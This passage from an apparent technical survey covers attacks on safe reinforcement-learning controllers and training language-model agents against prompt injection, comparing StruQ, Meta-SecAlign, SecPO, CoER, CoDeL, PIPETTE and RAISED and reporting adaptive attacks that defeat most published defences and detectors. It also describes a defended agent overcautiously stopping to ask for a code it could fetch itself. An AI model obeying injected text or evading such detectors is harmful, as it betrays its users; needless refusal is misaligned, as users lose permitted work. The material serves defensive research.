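Liu and colleagues start with a small r because a strong attacker could stop an untrained policy from exploring. They adjust λ with a PID controller, which responds to the size, history and trend of the violation. The controller dampens swings like the cycle between the quick and careful invoice policies.

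The loop also measures reward on attacked runs, whereas F counts failures on clean inputs. The method therefore optimizes the policy to perform well under attack, and nothing in the objective preserves its performance on clean inputs.

### Two attackers

Against a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which its "action" is the altered observation. Liu and colleagues approximate the solution with the cost critic Q_c. In state s, the maximum-cost attacker shows the policy

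> the observation s′ within r of s that maximises the average of Q_c(s, a) over the actions a the policy takes on seeing s′

The maximum-cost attacker starts from the true observation and takes up to 200 small gradient steps towards a higher predicted cost, staying within the permitted range. The maximum-reward attacker does the same with the reward critic, to make the robot earn more reward.

An attack that helps the robot earn more reward can also make it unsafe, because safety and reward conflict in these tasks. Liu and colleagues call a problem "tempting" if some policy earns more than the best policy within the limit. Any such policy must break the limit, so an attack that makes the best policy within the limit earn more than before also pushes that policy over the limit.

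If the agent can mix policies, the best policy also has an average cost exactly at the limit, so any attack that raises its cost will break the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, a policy has an average cost of 3, and a tempting policy has an average cost of 23. Using the tempting policy in one run out of ten brings the average cost to exactly 5 and earns more reward, so the first policy wasn't the best available.

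In practice, trained policies don't quite reach the cost limit. The limit was 5 in every task, and in four of the six tasks the undefended policies had an average cost below 1.4 without an attack. But they still left little physical margin for error. In one task, a small distortion raised a car's average cost from 0.2 to 184 in runs of 200 steps, presumably because the car had learned to drive just under the speed limit.

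The maximum-reward attack raised the same car's reward from 561 to 625, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement. An older attack, which makes the policy's actions differ as much as possible from its usual ones, cut the reward to 501 and left the cost at 0.04. Even random noise produced a higher cost, 17. A disrupted car tends to drive slowly and stay under the speed limit, so an attack designed to lower reward can make an unsafe policy look safe.

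The maximum-reward attack isn't always hidden by a high reward. It raised reward in four of the six tasks but cut one drone's reward from 707 to 122.

### What the training achieved

The six tasks combine three robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") with two courses. In Run, the robot earns reward for covering distance but must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe zone. The radius r was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots in both training and testing.

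The table lists the reward without an attack, then the average cost per run under the maximum-cost attack, and then that under the maximum-reward attack.

| Task | Undefended | Trained against maximum-cost attacker | Trained against maximum-reward attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561; 184.0 / 184.1 | 506; 0.0 / 0.0 | 498; 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346; 79.0 / 78.8 | 263; 3.0 / 13.5 | 226; 3.6 / 6.6 |
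| Ant-Run | 703; 65.6 / 120.7 | 615; 2.2 / 5.3 | 596; 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447; 38.6 / 89.2 | 270; 1.4 / 9.0 | 275; 2.2 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707; 24.1 / 20.0 | 310; 0.9 / 11.2 | 358; 6.8 / 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187; 67.4 / 80.6 | 122; 1.9 / 9.0 | 123; 5.7 / 3.0 |

Training against either attacker greatly reduced the agents' cost under attack. It also reduced their reward when there was no attack, by amounts ranging from about a tenth in Car-Run to more than half in Drone-Circle. Training with random noise was a poor substitute, since the car in Car-Run still had a cost of 184 under both attacks.

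### Robust to which attacker?

Liu and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within its limit under the maximum-cost attacker, it does so under every perturbation of the same size, since by definition none can cause a higher cost. But the proof applies to the exact attacker, which training approximates with a learned critic and a limited number of gradient steps.

The policies trained against the maximum-cost attacker met the cost limit of 5 under that attack in all six tasks, but under the maximum-reward attack they met it only in Car-Run. An exact maximum-cost attacker would always cause at least as much cost as a maximum-reward attacker with the same r, so the one in the experiments failed to find large violations. In the clearest case, a drone trained with random noise had an average cost of 0.04 under the maximum-cost attack and 33.3 under the maximum-reward attack.

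Training against the maximum-reward attacker gave more even results, but the policies still exceeded the limit under one attack or the other in three of the six tasks.

Training against a stronger attacker narrows the gap but does not close it. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) warns that an agent trained in alternation with an attacker may adapt to that type of attacker. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore keep adding attackers to a collection and train each new agent against a mixture of them. Once this process converges, they regard the agent as robust to the attacks the adversary has learned, and training alone cannot justify a stronger claim.

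The same gap appears in a method that separates safety from the task. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani train one policy to cause as many violations as possible and a second to act as differently from it as possible. The second policy takes over whenever the predicted cost of the agent's next action is too high. Their safety argument depends on the first policy having found the worst possible behaviour.

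### Perturbations linked across time

An attacker that can choose a new perturbation at every step may shift a reading up at one step and down at the next. Liang and colleagues point out that real disturbances rarely behave like this, since wind usually blows from the same direction for a while. They limit how much the perturbation can change between steps, often to a fifth of r. This limit only removes options, so it can't increase the maximum damage the attacker could do. In practice, the limited attacker often does more damage because it has fewer options to search and because a steady push in one direction is hard to correct.

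Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, apply this idea to agents with a cost limit. Their attacker tries to raise cost and lower reward at once, and its allowance for change between steps grows during the run. Their defence doesn't train against an attacker at all. For each state, it computes a range that contains every action the policy could take on seeing any observation within r of the true one. A network then learns the highest future cost that could follow if the worst of those actions occurred at every step:

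> worst-case cost now = immediate cost + γ × the largest worst-case cost over the actions an attacker could induce next

A multiplier increases the penalty on this estimate whenever it exceeds the limit. TCRL also restricts how strongly rewards can correlate from one step to the next and how abruptly their spread can change. Xu and colleagues intend these restrictions to stop an attacker from learning to predict the rewards.

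The table compares TCRL with training against Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attacker. It shows each method's average cost under the plain maximum-cost attack and the linked attack, with the same r for both attacks.

| Task | Trained against maximum-cost attacker: plain / linked | TCRL: plain / linked |
|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 / 25.3 | 15.6 / 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 / 29.3 | 6.6 / 1.6 |
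| Car-Circle | 2.7 / 2.8 | 7.6 / 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.2 |

Each method does better against the attack it was designed for. If we judge each policy by its worse result, TCRL is safer for the ball and less safe for the car. The largest reduction Xu and colleagues report, 190.77-fold, is relative to noise training in Car-Run. Compared with maximum-cost training in the same task, TCRL halved a cost that was already small.

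The linked attack may also be weak against TCRL. It is designed to lower reward, but TCRL earned more under the attack than without it in all four tasks, rising from 760 to 900 in Car-Run. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a cautious strategy that helps under attack. It could also mean that the attacker failed to find the policy's weak points, just as the maximum-cost attacker failed to find those of the noise-trained drone.

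Removing the worst-case cost network raised the cost in Ball-Run from 1.6 to 27.6 and also raised it in every other task. Removing the restrictions on reward mainly lowered the reward, and in two tasks the cost fell to zero. The safety therefore comes from the cost network, and there is little evidence that the reward restrictions confuse attackers.

### Penalizing sensitivity instead of attacking

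A policy that acts almost the same on the true observation and on every altered one gives an attacker little to work with. Regularisation methods train for this by adding a penalty on the difference, so they need no attacked runs. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

> reward lost under attack ≤ α × average change in the policy's action probabilities under the worst perturbation

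where α is twice the largest reward for a single step, divided by (1 − γ)². With γ at 0.99, the bound only becomes informative when the average change is below 1%, because the reward for a whole run can't vary by more than the bound would otherwise allow.

Earlier methods gave the penalty a fixed weight, which developers had to find by trial and error. Andam and colleagues turn the penalty into a constraint. The developer chooses the largest acceptable loss of reward under attack, for example 20% of the clean reward, and a multiplier, λ, rises while the estimated loss is above that limit. Because α is so large, they also rescale the constraint's gradient to match the reward's, so that λ alone sets the balance between the two.

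Researchers tested the methods on three simulated walking and running robots. For each method and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers of three types with different settings, which took about 1,400 processor-hours. For the two-legged Walker2d, the lowest average reward under any type of attack was 401 with the fixed penalty and 3,866 with the learned one. The learned penalty also did better on HalfCheetah (4,802 versus 3,796) but slightly worse on Hopper (1,074 versus 1,129). A constrained method had the best result for each robot, but it was not always the same one.

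The constraint often failed in the tests. Of the six policies trained with a maximum acceptable loss, five lost more than that under the worst attack. The Walker2d policy was allowed to lose 10% and lost about 33%. The comparison is rough because the allowance applies to discounted reward during training. But Andam and colleagues make approximations that permit violations. They drop one term of the bound to avoid overcautious updates, and they estimate α from the rewards in recent runs instead of the largest possible reward.

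The constraint also applies to reward under attack and includes no separate measure of harm. A policy that earns more reward by breaking the speed limit therefore satisfies it, and the maximum-reward attack causes this behavior.

Liu and colleagues had tried a similar penalty in their tasks and found it unreliable. In Car-Circle, a policy trained with it still incurred a cost of 126 under the maximum-cost attack. When they based the penalty on their own two attackers, some robots learned almost nothing. They suggest that the policy stopped exploring because the penalty made it copy its ordinary behaviour in situations where bolder actions earned more reward.

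A later attack on the same trained policies reversed the ranking. The attack, described in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), needed no access to the policy's network or critics. The attacker used 20 recordings of safe runs and practice in a copy of the environment to learn which situations a safe robot avoids, learn how actions lead to them, and build a stand-in policy for rehearsing the attack.

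In Car-Circle, the undefended policy had a cost of 97 under the attack, compared with 65 for the policy trained against the maximum-cost attacker and 0.8 for the one with a sensitivity penalty based on that attacker. In Drone-Run, training against the maximum-cost attacker raised the cost under attack from 66 to 108. The policy with the sensitivity penalty had no cost, but its reward without an attack was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended policy.

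Fan and colleagues set the radius r to 0.10, twice the value used to train the car and four times the value used to train the drone. Their results show that robustness at one radius can disappear at a larger one, so they don't refute the earlier results. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained policy of each type per task.

Their method drove a small, undefended physical robot off the track in 17 of 19 trials, while random noise of the same size never did. They altered the robot's processed sensor data directly, so the experiment doesn't show that somebody could do the same by tampering with the camera's view.

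### What changes when the agent reads text

These methods depend on conditions that an invoice agent doesn't meet. The attacker can improve a perturbation in small steps because a slightly different speed reading leads to a slightly different action and predicted cost. It can't do this with text, because there is nothing halfway between two account numbers. Text also has no natural perturbation radius that training could start small and increase.

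Simulated control tasks and language-agent tasks differ just as much in how harm is measured. The simulator knows the robot's true speed and position, so it can apply the safety rule exactly at every step, whatever the attacker shows the policy. For a language agent, deciding whether an email leaked something confidential often takes judgement. If the developer has another model make that judgement, the measure of harm used in training can be wrong, and an attacker may be able to fool that model as well as the agent. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues more broadly that attack and defence problems are less clearly defined for language models than for earlier systems, and harder to solve and evaluate.

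Training in these simulated tasks is also much smaller in scale than training a language-model agent. Andam and colleagues' policies have two layers of 64 units, small enough to bound the network's output for every observation within r during training. Liu and colleagues could train a policy on four processors in four hours to seven days with an attacker altering every observation. A language-model agent has billions of parameters, and a single practice run may involve dozens of tool calls, so a developer can train on far fewer attacked runs.

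## Training language-model agents against prompt injection

Searching for damaging perturbations takes a lot of computation when they are text. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest attacks that use a model's gradients take about a minute per example on one graphics processor. Attacking each of their 19,157 training examples once would take about 320 processor-hours, and the attacks would go out of date as the model changed. They also tried altering the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which a program can adjust smoothly, but this wasn't effective. Most methods therefore use another language model to generate attacks. This attacker has access to the defended model's answers but not its weights, and its strength depends heavily on how many attempts it gets.

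The harm score usually records only whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, but even that can be hard to judge. In SEP, a collection of short tasks with planted instructions, each instruction comes with a word that should appear in the answer only if the model obeyed. The official check searches for that word as a string of letters, so if the word is "cat", an answer containing "indicate" counts as a successful attack. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 answers by hand and found that the check had wrongly flagged 67. They now collect nine verdicts from three language models and count an attack only if all nine agree, which produced no errors on the same answers.

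AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids such judgements by having a program check what the agent did. It has 97 user tasks in four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Pairing them with attackers' tasks gives 949 combinations. H(π, δ) is then the probability that the agent carries out the attacker's task, so it doesn't count damage the attacker didn't ask for.

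### From StruQ to Meta-SecAlign

Sizhe Chen, the lead researcher on SecPO, also led the work on three earlier defences, including StruQ. StruQ puts untrusted text in a separate slot in the model's input, and the software that assembles the input prevents text in that slot from being presented as a genuine user message. To teach the model what the slot means, the developer fine-tunes it on examples that contain planted instructions, where the correct output ignores those instructions.

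SecAlign also trains on wrong answers, pairing a preferred response that follows the user's instruction with a rejected one that follows the attacker's. Meta-SecAlign builds these pairs automatically from a general collection of instructions. For example, the developer might take a request to summarize an email and insert an unrelated translation request into the email. The preferred response is the undefended model's summary of the original email, and the rejected response is the same model's answer to the translation request.

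On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of a fixed attack on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, from 26.9% to 2.2%. It helped much less against an adaptive attacker. When Chen and colleagues gave the attacker 800 attempts per task, at least one attempt succeeded in 78.8% of tasks, compared with 81.3% for the undefended model.

### An insecure model as the reference

Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of answers. Let g be the log-probability a model gives the preferred answer minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. For each pair, DPO minimises

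> −log σ(β × [g of the trained model on the injected input − g of the undefended model on the injected input])

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and β is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. The loss approaches zero once the trained model favours the preferred answer much more than the undefended model does.

This is a low standard, because the injection may have hijacked the undefended model. Under standard assumptions, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for good answers minus a penalty for moving away from the undefended model on injected inputs. The penalty helps the model keep its general abilities, but on these inputs it also pulls the model back towards following the attacker's instructions.

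SecPO, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the reference. They imagine an ideal model that behaves like the undefended one on clean inputs and responds to an injected input as if somebody had removed the injection. Its answers to injected inputs would therefore match the undefended model's answers to the clean versions. Nobody has such a model, but the developer made each injected input from a clean one and can run the undefended model on that. The SecPO loss is

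> −log σ(β × [g of the trained model on the injected input − g of the undefended model on the clean input])

Suppose the undefended model's g is +100 on a clean email and −40 on the same email with an injection, and training has so far brought the new model's g to +20 on the injected email. DPO compares +20 with −40, so the pressure from this example has fallen to about 0.25% of its maximum, whereas SecPO compares +20 with +100, so the pressure is still above 99.9%.

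For any one example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the model in the same direction. SecPO pushes harder on examples where the injection changed the undefended model's preference most, so its effect differs from that of taking larger steps. On the same data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the hijacked answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

### Putting strong attacks into training

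Meta-SecAlign trains on simple, fixed injections. SecPO searches for a strong injection for each training example over 30 rounds. In each round, an attacker model proposes eight injections, the model being trained responds to each, and a judge model scores how far each response advances the attacker's task. The attacker uses the scores to improve its next proposals. After all 240 attempts, the model trains on the injection with the best score.

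This procedure closely resembles the worst-case problem because it searches for the most damaging perturbation of each example before every update. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 processors. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight processors. The injections targeted the smaller model's weaknesses, but training on them also protected the larger one.

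The table shows how often three adaptive attacks succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B on SEP. Training used none of these attack methods. The genetic and tree searches had up to 800 attempts per example, while the trained attacker had 10 and was a small model that learned from the defended model's answers.

| Attack | Undefended (%) | Meta-SecAlign (%) | DPO with strong attacks (%) | SecPO with strong attacks (%) |
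|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 100.0 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Tree search | 100.0 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Trained attacker | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The highest success rate across the three attacks was 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign and 13.3% against SecPO. Stronger training attacks account for part of the improvement and the new loss for the rest, though the comparison did not include a version trained with the new loss and the old attacks.

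SEP and the training data both consist of single requests. On AgentDojo, where the agent uses tools over several steps, the genetic search succeeded within 800 attempts on 7 of 80 tasks (8.8%), compared with 63 (78.8%) for Meta-SecAlign. In every AgentDojo test, the program around the model repeated the user's request as an extra defence.

Training had little effect on the model's usefulness. Across nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics, the largest drop from the undefended model was 0.9 percentage points. On AgentDojo without attacks, task completion rose from 89.7% to 90.7%. Eight of the nine results are also for inputs without attacks. The ninth, from a collection of agent tasks called DTaP, is the share of tasks completed under attack, which rose from 65.8% to 74.5%.

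The remaining risk varied by task. Fixed attacks succeeded in 7.6% of the 1,838 DTaP cases, but in 12.3% of the 481 where the planted request closely resembled the user's task. Successful searches for attacks against the SecPO model on AgentDojo cost $34.90 on average, too little to deter a fraudster trying to steal the invoice agent's €1,840.

Chen and colleagues trained and tested Qwen with step-by-step reasoning switched off, although agents often use it. They also used their saved attacks in SecOPD, a related method for training reasoning models. With reasoning on, attacks on the resulting model succeeded 15.5% of the time on DTaP, compared with 52.4% for the undefended model.

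### Training the attacker and agent together

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) show in *CODEL* that a defence against fixed attacks can be less effective when those attacks are modified. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful action came later in the run, leaving the attacker's goal and the position of the injection unchanged. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a separate model that screens the agent's actions.

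One response is to keep changing the attacks as the agent learns. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker and an agent that both start from the same nine-billion-parameter model. The attacker can plant text at several points in a run and sees the agent's visible actions before each new attempt. Training also reuses earlier versions of both, so that the agent keeps its defences against old attacks and the attacker faces varied agents.

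The agent earns 1 for completing the user's task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 for carrying out the attacker's task, even if it also completes the user's. Co-training the agent with a changing attacker reduced attack success from 41.3% to 25.8%. Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks alone reduced it to 31.0%, so the changing attacker made a modest difference.

The largest improvement came afterwards, when Zhang and colleagues trained the agent to imitate two larger models. The larger models carried out tasks while the saved attackers tried to hijack them. The team kept only runs that completed the task without a successful attack, and fine-tuned the agent on these plus some successful runs in which no injection had appeared. The attack success rate fell to 0.2%. The agent safely completed 76.2% of tasks when attacked, up from 39.6% before any training, and 80.5% when there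 was no attack, up from 77.9%.

A separate test isolated the two ingredients. It compared agents that had imitated the same number of runs, with these attack success rates:

| Agent before imitation | Imitated runs under fixed attacks (%) | Imitated runs under saved attackers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Co-trained agent | 9.0 | 0.3 |

Co-training therefore provided a better starting agent and produced attackers that led to better examples. But copying stronger models accounts for much of the gain, since the original model reached 15.0% without co-training.

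The 0.2% figure is for an attacker from the same training process. When GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, attacked the agent on a different benchmark, it succeeded in 14.1% of cases, compared with 15.8% before the imitation stage. The imitation stage therefore did little to stop unfamiliar attacks, although it nearly eliminated familiar ones. It also increased the share of tasks completed safely from 70.4% to 77.1%.

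CoDeL leaves the attacker's weights unchanged. In each round, a large language model runs a new search for attacks on the current agent, favouring those that succeed and whose effects appear late. The agent then trains on what the search found. For Qwen2.5-7B on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 36.4% to 4.2%, and task completion without attacks rose from 63.2% to 77.9%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the search with a fixed set of attacks, attack success was 9.7%. Two outside collections of adaptive attacks succeeded against the fully trained agent in 8.1% and 12.4% of cases.

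In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train an attacker and a defender, which is a chat model, in alternation. The attacker plays a hostile user asking for harmful content, so the defender can simply refuse. The defender earns one reward for resisting these requests and another for helping with harmless ones. The researchers report that the defender became competitive with earlier defences on safety while keeping its general abilities. However, the attacker settled on a narrow range of attacks, which may leave the defender weak against others. Two recent techniques for keeping the attacks varied didn't solve this problem.

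### PIPETTE and the variety of attacks

An attacker that succeeds more often may be worse to train against if it keeps using the same trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded against a four-billion-parameter agent on 33.4% of the tasks, and PISmith succeeded on 68.8%. But after reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was more vulnerable than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it in 47.5% of test cases, compared with 27.5% for the other agent. PISmith's attacks produced the less robust agent in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

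PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward when it succeeds with a strategy that a language model judges to be new compared with its earlier successes. Training the same small agent on the resulting attacks reduced the worst attack success rate to 20.0%. This supports the case for variety but doesn't prove it, because the sets of attacks also differed in size and nobody had checked the language model's judgements against human ones.

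The agent starts training only after this search finishes. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. A separate reward encourages it to check, before acting, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its planned actions serve the user.

PIPETTE also scores individual tokens, which shows the agent where a run went wrong. Because the developer knows which text is the injection during training, a program can compare how likely the model would be to write each token if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. Tokens that are more likely under the instruction to ignore the injection get a higher reward.

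The table shows results on AgentDojo. The genetic search had up to 248 attempts on each of 40 pairs of user and attacker tasks.

| Model and defence | Attack success rate (%) | Clean tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 17.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 2.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 30.0 | 84.5 |
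| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 5.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, undefended | 92.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 10.0 | 49.5 |

PIPETTE was tested against a weaker attack than SecPO, so its 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B isn't necessarily better than SecPO's 8.8%. The attack on PIPETTE used a four-billion-parameter model, while the attack on SecPO used Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than three times as many attempts. PIPETTE also reduced the share of user tasks Qwen completed under attack from 97.5% to 90.0%. Because PIPETTE searches only against the original model, it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

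### The cost in unfinished tasks

Estimates of how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness vary widely, even for the same method. On AgentDojo without attacks, Meta-SecAlign lowered task completion by about two percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B in tests by Chen and colleagues, and by about ten for Llama-3.1-8B in the tests of PIPETTE. Yang and colleagues retrained it on Qwen2.5-7B and measured a drop of nearly 18 points. The models, test tasks and surrounding software all differed, so a developer can't assume that a drop measured on one agent applies to another.

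*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) identifies one way trained agents lose useful behaviour. In one test, a user asked an agent to change a password, which required a verification code that the agent could retrieve with its tools. The original model found the code and changed the password. The defended model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it was instructed to complete the task without help. Training had repeatedly penalised it for following directions in tool results and given it few examples where following them was right.

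In RAISED, the undefended model generates practice tasks, many of which depend on legitimate guidance in a tool result. A copy of the model then learns to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities on the clean version of each task, whether or not the copy's input contains an injection. SecPO has the same aim, but RAISED copies the desired behaviour directly and doesn't use rejected answers.

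For a Gemma model on AgentDojo, RAISED reduced attack success from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered task completion in the absence of attacks by one percentage point. The recipe behind Meta-SecAlign achieved the same robustness but lowered completion by seven points. The test used only fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign had also performed well against those before adaptive attacks defeated it.

### Where the harm limit sits

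None of these methods takes a harm bound ε as an input. The table shows how each one discourages harm during training.

| Method | How harm enters training | What controls its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign and SecPO | The hijacked answer is the rejected one in each pair | A fixed β |
| CoER, co-training | A reward of −1 for a hijacked run | Fixed rewards and the share of attacked tasks |
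| CoER, imitation | The developer discards hijacked runs | The choice of examples |
| CoDeL | A reward of −8 for a hijacked step | Separate standardisation of each reward term |
| Attacker-defender GRPO | A lower reward for complying with a harmful request | Fixed weights and the share of harmful requests |
| PIPETTE | No outcome reward for a hijacked run, plus token scores | Fixed weights |
| RAISED | No harm score; the model copies clean behaviour | The choice of examples |

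The fixed rewards imply a trade-off between harm and task failure, which also depends on how many training tasks contain attacks. In CoER, a hijacked run earns 2 points less than a safe success, while a failed clean task earns 1.2 points less than a completed one. Three quarters of the training tasks contain attacks, so a one-percentage-point rise in attack success lowers the average reward as much as a five-percentage-point rise in clean failures, if the number of safe failures under attack stays the same. If a developer added clean tasks until only half the tasks contained attacks, the equivalent rise in clean failures would fall to about 1.7 percentage points, with no change to the penalty for harm.

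Yang and colleagues chose CoDeL's penalty more deliberately. They assumed that an agent facing a suspicious instruction could either follow it or stop, and calculated that stopping would earn more reward on average if the chance of an attack exceeded 27%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 60% for CoER. With PIPETTE's outcome reward alone, stopping never earns more than following the instruction, because an unfinished task and a stolen payment both earn zero.

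The 27% threshold is valid for CoDeL's raw rewards, but training doesn't preserve it. Like the constrained version of GRPO by Girgis and colleagues, CoDeL standardises each reward term separately before adding the terms together. If a group of attempts contains only refusals and hijacked steps, the standardised safety scores are therefore the same whether the penalty is 8 or 12.

The closest thing CoDeL has to a limit on harm is its early-stopping rule, which ends training if the attack success rate stays below 5% in training, or below 3% in validation, for five consecutive rounds. But exceeding those thresholds doesn't increase the penalty for harm, and training ends after 12 rounds even if the rates are still above them. Le and colleagues' *Self-Evolving Defense* has an explicit constraint, but it applies to task completion rather than harm.

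These methods don't solve the constrained problem, but the best of them can improve both safety and task completion. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues trained three agents on the same PIPETTE attacks. Switching from ordinary reinforcement learning to imitation cut the worst attack success rate from 10.0% to 5.0%, but also reduced clean completion from 35.1% to 29.9%. PIPETTE's full training beat both on both measures, with 2.5% attack success under the genetic search and 41.2% completion. The invoice company would still have to check afterwards whether such a policy met its 1% bound.

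A developer could turn CoER's co-training into a constrained method by replacing the fixed penalty for a hijacked run with a multiplier that rises when the measured hijack rate is above a chosen bound and falls when it is below. However, the multiplier would respond only to attacks that the training attacker finds. The final CoER agent has a measured rate of 0.2%, so under a 1% bound the multiplier would fall towards zero, even though GPT-5.4 can still hijack the agent in 14.1% of cases.

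## What attack tests can show

Worst-case harm is at least as high as the harm from any one attack. For example, GPT-5.4's attacks on the final CoER agent succeeded 14.1% of the time, so the agent's worst-case harm on those tasks is roughly 14% or more. A single attack can therefore refute a claim that worst-case harm is at most 1%.

A search that finds nothing shows only that the attacks tried do little harm. A worse one may be among the rest, so the search doesn't set an upper limit on harm. A tester who had tried a billion 20-token strings every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than one in 10⁷³ of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings. Only a certificate can cover the strings nobody tried, because it proves that harm stays under a stated value for every perturbation in a set.

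### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence that a defence works if the search was thorough. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and against jailbreaks, in which a model's own user tries to get forbidden content out of it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power.

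The researchers drew on four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and attacks written by people. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work, adapted it to that defence, and allowed it a large amount of computing power. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand so that scoring errors wouldn't count as successes.

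| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO | 96% and 98% (two methods) |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
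| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| A check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the tests mostly followed each defence's original paper. The contrast is clearer with fixed attacks, which had succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and in 2% against Meta-SecAlign.

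The automated search also missed some attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. A developer who relied on the search alone would have passed nearly a third of these scenarios.

These results refute the near-zero rates, but they don't show that the defences are worthless or that later ones will fail. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left aside how much effort each attack took, and they grant that detectors still stop unsophisticated attackers. They also note that in image recognition, the only defence that had given meaningful robustness was training a model against attacks optimised as it trained. SecPO took that approach a year later, and in tests by Chen and colleagues a similar search succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case rate.

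A search for attacks can also fail because it targets the wrong harm. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, point out that many tests measure whether an attacker can make a model abandon its task. They built attacks whose goal resembles a legitimate answer, such as a workshop announcement with the start time moved from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. They tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign with three attempts per task, without adapting the attacks to the model. Attacks with the usual goals succeeded in 3.2% of language tasks, compared with 36.7% for attacks meant to make the answer subtly wrong and 18.4% for those meant to make it harmful.

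### What a run of harmless trials supports

If Δ is a short list, a tester can try everything on it, and the only uncertainty left comes from chance. Suppose the tester runs one attack against the invoice agent 300 times and sees no harm. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the probability of 300 harmless runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence, n harmless runs give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. One harmful run among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

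The test can fail policies that meet the bound. A policy that does harm in 0.5% of runs, half the bound, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without an incident. A fairer test would use more runs and allow a few harmful ones.

Testing 100 attacks requires 300 harmless runs for each attack, or 30,000 in all, because the most damaging attack determines the worst-case harm. If 300 runs were split across all 100 attacks, each would get three runs, and an attack that works 20% of the time would go unnoticed about half the time.

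For attacks that aren't on any list, the calculation needs 300 independent draws from some distribution of attacks, and the resulting limit applies only to the average over that distribution. Suppose a language model writes a new attack for each run, and one in 10,000 of its attacks hijacks the agent every time while the rest fail. The tester has a 97% chance of seeing no successful attack in 300 runs, and would then correctly conclude that average harm is below 1%, since it is 0.01%. But a fraudster who finds one of the successful attacks could put it on every invoice and hijack the agent each time.

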